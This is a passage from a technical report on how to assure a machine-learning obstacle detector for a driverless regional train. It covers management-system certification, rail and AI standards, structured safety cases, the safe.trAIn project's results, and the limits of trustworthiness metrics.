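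Clauses 9 and 10 cover internal audits, management reviews and corrective action. Suppose an internal auditor finds a crouching child labelled as a bush. The supplier has to correct the label, look for the cause and check whether the same labeller made similar mistakes elsewhere. An assessor can learn more from a record of this work than from an audit report with no findings, because the record shows that the process finds errors.

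Five of the Annex A controls cover how the supplier manages data, acquires it, sets quality requirements for it, records its origin and prepares it for training. The lifecycle controls run from written requirements through verification and validation to monitoring and event logs. The supplier decides what the requirements say. "At least 500 approaches to a person crouching at dusk" would meet the control on data quality, but so might "all images shall be in focus". The supplier may also leave out controls if it gives reasons in a statement of applicability, so the assessor should ask for that document as well as the certificate.

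### Who certifies, and what they check

Since 2025, certification bodies have had a standard for these audits, ISO/IEC 42006. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, according to *International Standards on AI*, an overview from the International Organisation of Legal Metrology (OIML). In the first of two stages, auditors read the documents to see whether the organisation is ready. In the second, they interview staff and examine records to see whether people follow the procedures.

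The auditors can examine only a sample. Suppose the supplier has 400 batches of labelled images and skipped the second check of the labels in eight of them. An auditor who picks ten batches at random will find none of the eight about four times in five. A sample this size is good enough to find a procedure that everybody ignores, but it can easily miss the eight batches, which could contain most of the crouching people in the collection.

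A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year, so a supplier that retrains annually releases about three networks under the same certificate. Auditors may bring in technical experts, but they certify only the management system. ISO/IEC 17021 forbids companies to put the certification mark on a product, or to use it in any way that suggests the product conforms. AIQI Consortium adds that a newly founded company may be able to obtain a certificate before it is fully operational, if its procedures and governance are in place, so a supplier might be certified before it has trained a detector.

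Schemes for certifying AI systems themselves are less developed. ISO/IEC 42007, a general framework for designing them, was still a draft in autumn 2026, and OIML gives 3 November as the closing date for comments.

### Where the records fit in the safety case

The table assigns the supplier's records to the management reports (Parts 2 and 3 of the safety case). The last column lists the related evidence that the technical safety report (Part 4) still needs from other sources.

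| Record | Where it fits | What Part 4 still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scope, statement of applicability, staff competence | Quality management report | All evidence of the network's behaviour |
| Origin, quality and preparation of data | Quality management report | Evidence that the detector works throughout the ODD |
| Internal audits and corrective actions | Quality management report | Qualification tests on the track |
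| AI risk assessment and treatment | Safety management report, as input to the list of hazards | The effects of faults, such as a failed camera |
| Impact assessment | Safety management report, as input to the list of hazards | The miss probability for each group at risk |
| Verification and validation procedure | Safety management report | Results against both parts of the target |
| Monitoring plan and event logs | Safety management report | The limits of light, weather and speed, and the application conditions |

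Test reports held in the supplier's management system belong in Part 4 as direct behavioural evidence, which the assessor has to judge on its merits. The certificate adds little to them, because the auditor did not examine whether the test encounters were representative of the line.

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, give an example of what a review of documents can overlook. They assessed a program that recognises emotions in faces for an art installation, using a mainly documentation-based questionnaire from the Fraunhofer research organisation. The documents gave an accuracy of about 54% across four emotions. Only technical tests showed that the program's average confidence in its answers was about 27%, barely above the 25% that an even spread across the four emotions would give.

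Autischer and colleagues then rebuilt the program, which reached 68% accuracy and passed their assessment for reliability and fairness. Its accuracy for people aged 70 and over was only 46%. They documented this weakness and accepted it, partly because elderly people were not the installation's main audience. That is reasonable for an art installation, but a detector supplier could follow the same procedure to accept poor accuracy on a subset of cases.

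### ISO 9001 and the operator's safety management system

Railways have long relied on management systems. Table A.9 of EN 50716 makes compliance with ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard, mandatory at every level. The table only highly recommends certification, and only for functions with a SIL. An ISO 9001 certificate does not exempt a supplier from any test or review that EN 50716 requires, and there is no reason an AI management-system certificate should.

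ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure as ISO 9001, and both require management reviews, internal audits and corrective action. The AIQI Consortium warns that organisations without ISO 9001 or its information-security counterpart may lack these foundations. A railway supplier will usually have them already, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate mainly adds information on AI-specific matters, such as the origin of the data and the impact assessment.

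The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/762* (2018) sets out the safety management system that train operators and infrastructure managers themselves need. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it follows ISO's common structure, and its seven headings, from context to improvement, match clauses 4 to 10 of that standard. But it is tied much more closely to results. A public authority issues the operator's certificate, and the operator must investigate accidents and check whether the system achieves its expected outcomes. Before a change, the operator must also identify the safety risks under the common safety method. An operator with a certified management system must therefore still assess a new detector.

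The operator must also control the risks from its suppliers. It has to define criteria for selecting them, which could include an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It must then set out the expected safety performance and duties to exchange safety information in the contract, and monitor whether the supplier complies. The duty to exchange information could matter a great deal for the regional train. If the supplier discovers on another railway that its detector misses people carrying umbrellas, the operator needs to know before the train next runs in the rain.

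### The European standard for the AI Act

For some purposes, EN 18286 is now a European alternative to ISO/IEC 42001. It sets out a quality management system for providers of AI under the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, the European standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, when the EU's Official Journal published the decision that cites it. Because of this citation, a company that follows EN 18286 can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements, which are mainly in Article 17 of the Act.

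EN 18286 has changed very little for trains so far, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) states that "this standard changes everything". Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires a quality management system, does not apply directly to a train's detector. Future rail rules are not required to take that article into account either, so the duty to have such a system might never reach railways by that route.

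A detector supplier could still find EN 18286 a useful template, because it deals more directly with the product than ISO/IEC 42001 does. The October draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), has clauses on verification and validation, data management, changes to AI systems and monitoring after sale. But it defines quality only as compliance with regulation, whereas ISO 9001 also includes what customers expect, so a 1% target that appears only in a contract would not count as quality under the draft.

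Neither standard is likely ever to contain a miss probability for railway obstacles. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that general AI standards can prescribe processes and forms of evidence, but each sector has to set its own thresholds. They mention a rail transport profile as one possibility. They also warn that when two authorities share the work, each may assume the other is responsible for a particular control. An AI auditor and a railway assessor could easily make this mistake over the labels, so the safety plan should state which of them will inspect the images.

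### How much organisational measures can carry

*Towards AI trustworthiness assessment framework for railway applications* (Ladj and Boussif, 2025) gives organisational evidence a larger role. Ladj and Boussif note that EN 50126 already applies one risk process to reliability, availability, maintainability and safety by adapting the definition of risk. They propose adapting that definition again so that the process also covers AI-specific risks and further attributes such as transparency and fairness. The assessment takes place at four levels.

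| Level | On the regional train | What people assess there |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The supplier and its management system | Governance, data policy and trends in the main attributes |
| Railway application | The detector in service on the line | AI-specific hazards, and whether the risks are acceptable |
| AI component | The network with its cameras and computer | Technical properties of the hardware and software together |
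| AI model | The trained network | Accuracy, robustness and completeness of the data |

Analysts work from the top down and from the bottom up. At the application level, they might identify the hazard that the detector misses a person crouching at dusk. They turn this hazard into lower-level requirements, such as a minimum number of recordings, and then use the network's results to reassess the hazard. The organisation supports this process by governing its data and tracking performance indicators. Ladj and Boussif consider ISO/IEC 42001 a suitable framework for this work because, in their view, trustworthiness depends on an organisation's practices and culture as well as on the product.

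Railway practice gives some support for counting an AI management-system certificate as evidence in a safety case. For systematic failures, assessors already rely on the developer having used the right methods. If a good process can count towards confidence in conventional software, it seems arbitrary to ignore it for a neural network.

There are two important differences, though. CENELEC's committee chose the methods for each SIL, whereas the supplier chooses most of the content of its AI management system. With conventional software, the assessor can also inspect the code, so the argument does not have to depend on the process alone.

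Ladj and Boussif leave to future work the criteria for accepting risks, the relationship between the AI and safety management systems, and a trial on obstacle detection. Without acceptance criteria, nobody can state how much of the risk the organisational measures cover. For the regional train, the safest rule is to give these measures no credit in the hazard-rate calculation and to credit only barriers. A horn that sounds before every level crossing is a barrier because it can still save a person whom the detector has missed. A well-run labelling department cannot do this. Its work has already affected the miss probability, so counting it as a barrier would count the same benefit twice.

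### Two certified suppliers with different miss rates

Suppose suppliers A and B both hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the same body and follow identical written procedures. Each must record at least 500 approaches to a crouching person at dusk, have two people label every image, and train until the score on a separate set of images stops rising. A films actors in ordinary dark clothing at several places along a line. B films its own staff at a depot, where they must wear orange vests. Both meet the requirement, so an auditor would find nothing wrong at either company. However, A's detector misses 0.2% of encounters and B's misses 3%.

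B's procedure should have specified the clothing, but this is obvious only after somebody has tested the detector on people in dark clothes. B's management system might then work as intended, with a corrective action and new recordings, and the next network might be as good as A's. That improvement would still depend on a test that the certificate did not require.

The certificate cannot help a buyer choose between A and B, since both have it, but it may still be evidence about certified suppliers in general. Suppose half the detectors on the market are as good as A's and half are as poor as B's, and that certified suppliers make 80% of the good ones but only 40% of the poor ones. With these invented figures, learning that a supplier is certified doubles the odds that its detector is good, from 1:1 to 2:1. No published data link certification to miss rates.

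A test is far more informative. The chance of getting through 300 representative encounters without a miss is

- for A: 0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55
- for B: 0.97³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00011

A clean result therefore multiplies the odds that the detector is good by about 5,100.

### How good records strengthen a test

The factor of 5,100 assumes that the test was sound. If some of the test recordings had been in the training data, B's detector might have passed as well. The same could have happened if B had tested twenty versions of the network and reported only the best result. If any detector would pass a compromised test, the value of a clean result depends heavily on how likely it is that the test was compromised.

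| Chance that the test was compromised | Factor by which a clean result multiplies the odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,100 |
| 0.1% | 500 |
| 1% | 55 |
| 10% | 6 |

With a 10% chance of a compromised test, the 300 encounters are only about three times as informative as the certificate. Records that reduce that chance to 1% make the same encounters about nine times more informative. Process evidence lowers doubt about a component most effectively when it reduces the chance that the test was compromised. The useful records show when and where each test recording was made, who had access to it, which version of the network the testers ran, and how many runs they made. An AI management system should produce many of these records anyway. The assessor should examine them directly, because an auditor's sample may not have included the test set.

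Process evidence also helps when a supplier makes small changes between full tests, because good records can show that the released network is the one that passed. Process evidence gives weaker support for claims about untested conditions. A team that holds regular hazard reviews is more likely to think of a person carrying an umbrella, but nobody can quantify the difference.

If nobody has tested the detector on this line, process evidence does not reduce doubt about whether it meets the 1% target there, however good the records are. Process evidence also should not outweigh a bad result. If B's detector misses nine people in 300 encounters, B's certificate is no reason to think the true miss rate is below 3%.

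## Building the argument for the trained model

No single test or document can show that a detector is safe enough. The developer has to divide this claim into smaller ones until each is concrete enough to check against evidence. With conventional software, the division can follow the design, so a claim about braking leads to claims about the modules that calculate the braking distance. A trained network has no modules that correspond to parts of its task. The safe.trAIn project therefore divided the claim according to the ways machine learning can go wrong. TÜV Rheinland then reviewed the resulting sample safety case.

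### Drawing the argument

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence is a fact that people can trust, such as a test result, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a standard way to draw claims, arguments and evidence as a tree.

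| Element | Shape | Example for the regional train |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The detector reports in time at least 99% of people and large objects in the train's path |
| Strategy (how the goal divides) | Parallelogram | Argue separately for each slice |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The ODD: daylight, dry weather, up to 100 km/h |
| Assumption | Oval | Slices occur on the line in the same proportions as in the test |
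| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Test report for a stated version of the network |

The tree makes unsupported goals easy to see, because they have nothing beneath them, but it cannot show whether a strategy is sound. If a developer divides the top goal by distance and posture but forgets low sun, every branch can still end in a circle and the tree will look complete.

### AMLAS as a starting point

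Developers can build the tree from existing argument patterns, which are ready-made pieces of a safety case that a developer fills in. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York in 2021, combines such patterns with a six-stage development process.

| Stage | Work on the regional train's detector |
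|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | State what the network does on the train and which part of the target it must meet |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn that part into requirements on the network |
| 3. Data management | Specify, collect and check the images |
| 4. Model learning | Train the network and justify the design choices |
| 5. Model verification | Test the network on data that the trainers have not used |
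| 6. Model deployment | Check that the results still hold with the train's own cameras and computer |

According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS covers offline supervised learning, in which developers train the network on labelled data before it enters service. This suits the detector, which must not keep learning in service. AMLAS safety requirements always concern the network's performance and robustness.

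Building the argument takes considerable work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied the method to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking in cars, and the process calls for 34 pieces of evidence. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) observe that the resulting argument is huge even though the car's operational design domain (ODD) was very restricted, and that nobody can tell whether the argument is complete or detailed enough.

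AMLAS is also generic. Its patterns do not assume any particular weakness of machine learning, so the developer has to know what to look for at each stage. A team could carry out the data stage carefully and never ask whether its computer-generated images resemble real ones.

### The Landscape of AI Safety Concerns

safe.trAIn's answer was to start from a list of known weaknesses. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, describe the method, which they demonstrate on the project's track detector. This is a network that marks every pixel of a camera image as track or not track, so that later software can work out whether a person is in the train's path. The method proceeds as follows, here with inaccurate data labels as the example.

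1. **List the relevant concerns.** A team of AI specialists, railway experts and safety engineers starts from a published list, strikes out what does not apply and adds what is missing. A supplier that uses no synthetic images can drop the concern about them. Label errors apply to any network that learns from labelled images.
2. **Split each concern into sub-goals for the use case.** For labels there are three: a labelling process that ensures accuracy, a measurement of the remaining errors and their effect, and an automatic search for wrong labels.
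3. **Write verifiable requirements.** Each must have a yes-or-no answer. Examples are that the labelling staff have passed a test on the guidelines, and that an inspector has reviewed more than a stated percentage of the labels.
4. **Assign a method to each requirement, and each method to a lifecycle phase.** Label checks belong to data preparation, whereas drift monitoring belongs to operation. The team records all this in a table with one row per combination, which an assessor can filter by phase or component.
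5. **Judge the evidence.** If a result falls short, the team corrects the problem and measures again until the network complies.

Labelling errors show why a concern needs to be split into parts. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that one person might label only the metal rails as track while another includes the whole track structure. Random slips do limited harm because networks can learn well despite them, but a consistent misunderstanding teaches the network the wrong thing. Inspecting a percentage of the labels would not reveal a misunderstanding that the inspector shares, so the written guideline has to prevent it.

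To measure the effect of label errors, the team trains the same network design twice, once on accurate labels and once on labels the team has deliberately corrupted. It then tests both networks on an independent set with accurate labels. Their scores must differ by no more than a limit *ε*. The result applies to the network installed on the train only if the team trained that network in the same way as the two experimental ones.

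Some requirements are not based on measurements. For poor design choices, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest requiring at least *n* independent experts to approve the developer's reasons. An assessor can verify this by counting the signatures, but the quality of the evidence depends on who signed.

Repeating step 5 gradually fits the network to the test images, so the last round needs images that were not used in any earlier round.

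### From "lack of robustness" to a threshold

A common definition of robustness, from the ISO/IEC vocabulary for AI, is the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which nobody can test. Schnitzer and colleagues split robustness concerns into deliberate attacks, natural conditions within the ODD, and weaknesses that nobody has thought of.

The project excluded attacks because its risk analysis judged it very unlikely that someone would craft an image to deceive the train. The corresponding requirement calls for a written argument that a team of experts approves. An assessor who works from EN 50716 may want more, because the standard's annex lists adversarial inputs among the unsolved challenges of machine learning.

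For natural conditions, the team derives a list from the ODD. The track detector's list has six entries: sensor noise, difficult light, dirt or damage on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects, and geometric changes to the image. The requirement is then

*P*(*Dᵢ*) ≥ *vᵢ* for every condition *i*,

where *Dᵢ* is a set of test images showing the condition, *P* is a performance score and *vᵢ* is the threshold. Real images of every condition are scarce, so the team makes *Dᵢ* by altering ordinary ones, for example by changing their brightness and contrast. The threshold should reflect how likely and how serious the condition is. Schnitzer and colleagues leave all the thresholds as symbols.

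For the regional train, we can use the 1% target to make the argument quantitative. Here *P* is the share of encounters in which the detector reports the obstacle in time. The miss probabilities, weighted by how often each condition occurs, must add up to no more than 1%. The shares below are illustrative.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Highest permitted miss probability | Contribution to the total |
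|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 90% | 0.6% | 0.54% |
| Low sun ahead | 6% | 3% | 0.18% |
| Dust on the camera window | 4% | 5% | 0.20% |
| **All encounters** | | | **0.92%** |

The requirement for low sun could then read: "When the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon and within 20 degrees of the direction of travel, the detector shall report in time at least 97% of the people and large objects in the train's path that are visible from 610 metres."

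These thresholds hold only for this line, because the overall miss rate depends on the mix of encounters. On an east-west line with low sun in 20% of encounters, a network exactly at these limits would miss about 1.3% overall. The supplier would have to tighten the requirement for low sun or stop the train from running driverless when the sun is low.

The search for unknown weaknesses ends in a similar formula. The team looks for changes to an image that would make the network fail, collects the resulting examples and requires a minimum score on them. The search is worthwhile, but the score covers only the weaknesses the search found, so it cannot support the sub-goal as Schnitzer and colleagues word it, that the analysis has shown no unknown weaknesses.

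### Where expert judgment enters

The numerical requirement for low sun depends on several human judgments, including that 10 degrees counts as low and that low sun occurs in 6% of encounters. The operator can check the 6% figure against weather records and the timetable. Severity is harder to express in the table. If children walk to school across the line in the low winter sun, 3% may be too lenient, even though the total stays below 1%.

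Experts also choose the score. For the track detector, Schnitzer and colleagues divide the number of pixels that both the network and the label mark as track by the number that either marks. On a straight, level line where the nearest visible track is 10 metres ahead, track more than 300 metres away makes up only about 0.1% of the track's pixels. A network could miss all of that distant track and still score about 99.9%. Braking depends on detecting the distant track, so no choice of threshold would make this score adequate.

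Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of one component's score on the safety of the whole train may be unclear, and they warn that definitive thresholds could create "a false sense of confidence". They propose that the specialists discuss the evidence together and document why they consider it adequate. Zeller and Schnitzer add that software can produce much of the evidence automatically but that people must still interpret some of it. For example, one of the project's data-checking tools draws three-dimensional histograms that an expert has to read.

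Railway engineers also use judgment when they estimate how often people get clear of a train, so the need for judgment is no reason to reject the method. But the assessor should be able to see each judgment and the reasons for it. The supplier should record every threshold, with its justification and any dissent, before running the test, because a supplier that already knows the model scored 96% will be tempted to decide that 96% is enough.

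### Results for the 22 concerns

safe.trAIn drew up a list of 22 concerns. Zeller and Schnitzer, who work for Siemens, the project's leader, report which kinds of evidence could deal with each.

| No. | Concern | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inadequate specification of the ODD | Process |
| 2 | Inadequate planning of performance requirements | Process |
| 3 | Insufficient development documentation | Process |
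| 4 | Inappropriate transparency to stakeholders | Process, including a user manual |
| 5 | AI-related hardware issues | Measurement of computing time on the real hardware |
| 6 | Untrustworthy data source | Process |
| 7 | Missing understanding of the data | Process |
| 8 | Discriminative data bias | Measurement |
| 9 | Inaccurate data labels | Measurement |
| 10 | Insufficient data representation | Measurement |
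| 11 | Inappropriate splitting of data into training and test sets | Measurement |
| 12 | Gap between synthetic and real data | **Not demonstrated** |
| 13 | Poor model design choices | Process |
| 14 | Over- and underfitting | Measurement |
| 15 | Lack of explainability | Measurement |
| 16 | Unreliability in corner cases | **Not demonstrated** |
| 17 | Lack of robustness | Measurement |
| 18 | Uncertainty | **Not demonstrated** |
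| 19 | Integration issues | Process, using established software practice |
| 20 | Operational data issues | Measurement on test tracks or in shadow mode |
| 21 | Data drift | **Not demonstrated** |
| 22 | Concept drift | Judged not relevant |

Measurement covers nine concerns, and process evidence covers eight. The project identified a suitable method for each of these concerns, but that does not show that the detector passed. Zeller and Schnitzer do not report the scores.

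The four failures have different causes. Researchers can measure how far synthetic images differ from real ones (12), but Zeller and Schnitzer knew of no publication showing that the difference is harmless. For corner cases (16), the project would have needed a way to find the rare, difficult situations within the ODD and a reliable way to detect scenes unlike anything in the training data. Researchers have published monitors for data drift (21), but nobody had applied them to this train.

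The sources disagree slightly about uncertainty (18). Zeller and Schnitzer state that the project did not address it, but Zeller's April 2025 talk, *safe.trAIn*, lists the calculation of uncertainties as partly implemented. Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß also describe software that combines the uncertainties of several detectors in Siemens Mobility's final report, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*. Both accounts can be true. A program can label a detection "80% certain" without anyone having checked that such detections are right 80% of the time, and the safety argument needs that check.

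All four concerns affect how well the network performs on inputs that differ from its training or test data. Although they are only four of the 22 concerns, they are serious because a test result supports the 1% target only if it also holds on the railway line. Some of the measured concerns also depend on these four. For example, the robustness test uses artificially altered images, so its result is only as reliable as the evidence that altered images behave like real ones (concern 12).

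The project dismissed concept drift (22) because it expected obstacles not to change much, and Zeller and Schnitzer remark that humans will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. That is reasonable for people, but vehicles do change. A new kind of delivery robot on a level crossing would be a problem whether it counts as concept drift or data drift in the safety case.

### What the partners concluded

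Meller and colleagues explain that the project aimed only for a safety case that made the approach clear, not a complete one. The partners implemented 20 metrics covering model performance, robustness, explainability and data quality. They drew GSN trees for the AI components and automatically generated validation reports for two of them, the track detector and a component that merges sensor data. For the whole system, they kept the structure of EN 50129 and added material on machine learning. They accepted that such a case must involve more uncertainty than usual and rely on relative instead of absolute evidence.

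TÜV Rheinland examined the result, and Röhrig (2025), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, found the safety case unconvincing in many respects. The reasons for the acceptance criteria and thresholds were weak. The interpretation of the heat maps meant to explain the network's decisions depended heavily on the viewer. The tests were too few, and their representativeness too doubtful, to support conclusions about real operation. The project had not examined whether its software tools were trustworthy, although errors in many of them could affect the network. The detector had also performed poorly in tests.

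Test data arrived late, which delayed the assessment and contributed to a three-month extension. Röhrig acknowledges that limited resources and data may explain the gaps in the argument. Röhrig considers the basic method promising and thinks it only needs to be carried out more fully and precisely, but no one has yet used it to produce a safety case that an assessor accepted.

The project's partners added a "section 2½" to the technical safety report. It covers dangerous failures that testers have found but developers cannot remove, often because retraining would cause new ones. The section is worth keeping after the project ends, because without it a safety case has no natural place for the supplier to admit such failures. On the regional train, it might record that the detector misses people in grey coats in front of concrete walls, that retraining made it miss cyclists instead, and that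 the operator has therefore limited the speed past the station wall.

Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025) sound much more positive in *Safe.trAIn*, the final report of the German standards body DIN. They credit the project with creating the prerequisites for driverless regional trains. The project produced two published specifications, one on terminology and one on describing a railway ODD, which are useful however well the detector performs. But TÜV Rheinland's view should count for more on readiness, because it is based on a review of the safety case. TÜV Rheinland was also a member of the consortium, so it had no obvious motive to be harsh. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* records that a second assessor derived test criteria from standards and examined AI-specific measures.

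Röhrig also doubts that other projects can simply copy the approach, because the partners tailored it to one application and to the parts they could test. The assessor's work changes from checking conformity with rules to giving an expert opinion on an individual argument. A supplier should therefore find out early whether its assessor has the expertise to do this.

### Dividing the ODD into small units

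Doubts about whether tests are representative are easier to settle if the developer has stated in detail what the tests should represent. Thomas and Conrad recommend dividing the ODD into many small units called micro-ODDs, an idea from Schleiss and colleagues (2022). A unit for the regional train might be "a crouching adult in dark clothes, 300 to 400 metres ahead, in low sun, with plants behind". For each unit, the developer writes a requirement, confirms that the training data represent the unit and tests the network on it.

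This restores part of the traceability that a trained network lacks. The assessor can trace the hazard to the unit, then to the images that cover that unit, and then to the test results. If the network fails in one unit, the developer knows which images to examine first. The share of units tested can also serve as the coverage figure that EN 50716 requires for functions with a SIL.

The line still does not reach the parameters. Thomas and Conrad suggest extending it with explainability methods, which could identify the parts of the network that are active when it meets a given requirement. They describe this as only a partial solution. The same parts may serve hundreds of units, so a developer could not assume that altering them for one unit would leave the others unchanged. Engineers also have no accepted way to measure coverage of the network's internal structure.

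The number of units grows quickly. With five distance bands, four kinds of light, four postures, three types of clothing, three backgrounds and two degrees of concealment, there are

5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 1,440 units.

Demonstrating the 1% miss probability in every unit would take 432,000 encounters, at about 300 per unit. Ten encounters per unit would take 14,400, which is more realistic, but ten successes in a row rule out only miss probabilities above about 26%. The developer can therefore use small units to find gaps in the data and serious weaknesses in the network. To demonstrate the 1%, it has to combine units into larger slices and justify the mix of encounters within each slice.

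Thomas and Conrad estimate that such measures, together with good control of the training data, might bring a learned component to roughly Basic Integrity, or possibly to the first level above it. They expect most safety-critical uses to need a higher level than that, and they rely on the architecture of the whole system to provide it.

### If every listed concern is gone, is the detector safe?

An assessor could accept all the evidence about the 22 concerns and still deny that it shows the detector is safe. The list may be incomplete, so a network might meet every requirement and still fail for a reason no researcher has yet described.

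The concerns may also combine. The robustness requirement applies to each condition separately, so a network can pass with low sun and with a dusty window without being tested on both together. Suppose low sun alone accounts for 5% of encounters, dust alone for 3% and both together for 2%. At the limits set above, the network's miss probability is 3% in low sun and 5% with dust. If sunlight scattered by the dust raises it to 30% when both are present, the overall miss probability is 1.44%, although the network has met every written requirement.

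Schnitzer and colleagues, and Zeller and Schnitzer, anticipate much of the first point. They do not claim that the list is complete, and they recommend extending it whenever a use case reveals a new concern. They compare it to established hazard identification methods, which also start from lists. In their view, ensuring that sub-goals fully cover a higher goal is a familiar difficulty in any top-down safety case.

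It is fair to compare the list of AI concerns to a railway hazard list, but the comparison makes the AI list look better tested than it is. Railway hazard lists draw on many decades of accidents, so an analyst can check whether a list would have covered the accidents that happened. The list of AI concerns comes mainly from research papers, and learned detectors on trains have almost no accident record to check it against. The two papers also do not deal with concerns that affect one another.

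Schnitzer and colleagues answer the objection better by claiming less. They state that addressing the concerns gives no estimate of the probability of harm, and that their method is one of several parts of a safety case. Zeller's talk lists five such parts: suitable processes, redundancy, an understanding of why the system behaves as it does, testing, and monitoring in service. Each is meant to make up for weaknesses in the others. The objection refutes the claim that addressing the 22 concerns proves safety, but on this reading the project did not make that claim.

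If the top goal of a supplier's tree rests only on the absence of concerns, one missing concern breaks the argument. It is safer to rest the 1% figure directly on observed encounters, which expose the network to combinations of conditions without anyone having to list them, and to use the concerns as reasons to believe those observations will hold in service. A missing concern then reduces confidence in the figure, but the observations remain valid.

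The supplier of the regional train's detector must also decide how to handle the four concerns that safe.trAIn left open. It can avoid the gap between synthetic and real data in its tests by using only real recordings, but it would then have to wait for suitable weather and film people in low sun. Seasonal tests with dummies would catch a large drift, though not a small one. The supplier has no comparable remedy for corner cases or uncertainty, so the safety case should list both as open and identify what protects a person on the track when the network is wrong.

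## What trustworthiness indicators measure and what they miss

safe.trAIn's partners implemented trustworthiness indicators for robustness, explainability and data quality, but none of these metrics counts missed obstacles. A supplier can't conclude from a good score that the detector finds people on the track without a further assumption, for example that a network with stable outputs is usually right. Researchers have tested several such assumptions and found weak support for most of them. The indicators are still useful because they take little effort to compute and can reveal a poor network before anyone has staged an encounter with an obstacle.

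### Data quality and coverage

Forster, Schilling and colleagues, in *AI Assessment in Practice*, describe a certification scheme that looks at the quality, completeness, representativeness and transparency of a data set. Quality includes correct labels, and an inspector can measure it as the share of sampled labels that are right. For completeness, a supplier can count how much of the operational design domain (ODD) its recordings reach:

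coverage = ODD units with at least *k* recordings ÷ all ODD units.

If the regional train's ODD has 1,440 units and 1,368 of them have at least ten recordings each, coverage is 95%.

A high coverage figure shows that the supplier collected the data its specification required. It supports a claim about missed obstacles only if the network learned what the recordings contain and the coverage units separate encounters that the network treats differently. For example, the certified supplier that filmed only its own staff in orange vests would have full coverage of "crouching at dusk" even if its network missed people without vests.

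The amount of training data can be a poor guide to performance. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear-day road images containing 16,784 people and 2,732 buses. On clear days, one of them, YOLO11m, found 55% of the people and 57% of the buses. It was no better at finding people despite having about six times as many examples of them, probably because people are smaller.

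The training set had no images taken in fog or at night, so its coverage of both conditions was zero. YOLO11m's mean average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed objects and false alarms over all thresholds) did not drop in fog but fell by 54% at night. A coverage report would have marked the two gaps as equally serious. It would still have been right to mark both, and a supplier who then tested the model in both conditions would have found the drop in night performance.

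### Neuron coverage

Some researchers measure coverage inside the network instead. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and each produces a number for every image. *DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage in 2017 as a replacement for code coverage:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test image ÷ all neurons.

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate above a set threshold at least once. High neuron coverage is harder to achieve than high code coverage, because a single image can run nearly all of a network's code. With a threshold of 0.75, *DeepXplore* (2017) found that 10,000 test images of handwritten digits covered only 58 to 84% of the neurons in three networks. To use high neuron coverage as evidence in a safety case, the supplier would have to assume that tests with higher coverage find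 more faults.

Early studies did not support this. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) summarises several of them. In one, the number of natural images a network misclassified did not correlate with the coverage those images achieved. In another, a test generator found fewer useful test inputs when it took coverage into account. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, reported that coverage-guided methods uncovered defects less effectively than methods that follow the network's gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the input.

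Later criteria are more elaborate but have the same problem. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2023 criterion that measures how widely neuron outputs vary. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so extra testing reduces the coverage. The criterion's inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers the figure, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In experiments, changing the order alone reduced coverage by up to 10.42%.

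Kim and colleagues also object to treating coverage as a measure of the ability to reveal faults. A test set of only difficult cases may reveal many faults but still have low coverage because it leaves out ordinary cases. For the regional train, a hundred images of people half hidden by hedges could be more useful than ten thousand images of people on platforms, regardless of neuron coverage.

### Robustness certificates

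A robustness certificate guarantees that *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *δ*) for every disturbance *δ* smaller than *c*, even when the model misses a person in *x*. The certificate in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), for example, applies to the class that the network ranks highest, whether or not that class is correct. A detector that never reports anything has the best possible certificate, because no disturbance changes its output.

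A supplier that quotes a certified radius should always report certified accuracy with it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reports this measure, which is the share of labelled test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

Certified accuracy still supports a claim about service only if the images in service lie within the radius of images that the network got right. The length of a disturbance is normally the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Take an image with one million pixels, each scaled from 0 to 1, and suppose that fog shifts every pixel by 0.1. The length is

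√(1,000,000 × 0.1²) = √10,000 = 100.

The networks in *Robust and Accurate* (2022) have average certified radii between about 0.4 and 0.7 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The change made by the fog is more than 160 times a radius of 0.6, and much smaller changes are also outside that radius.

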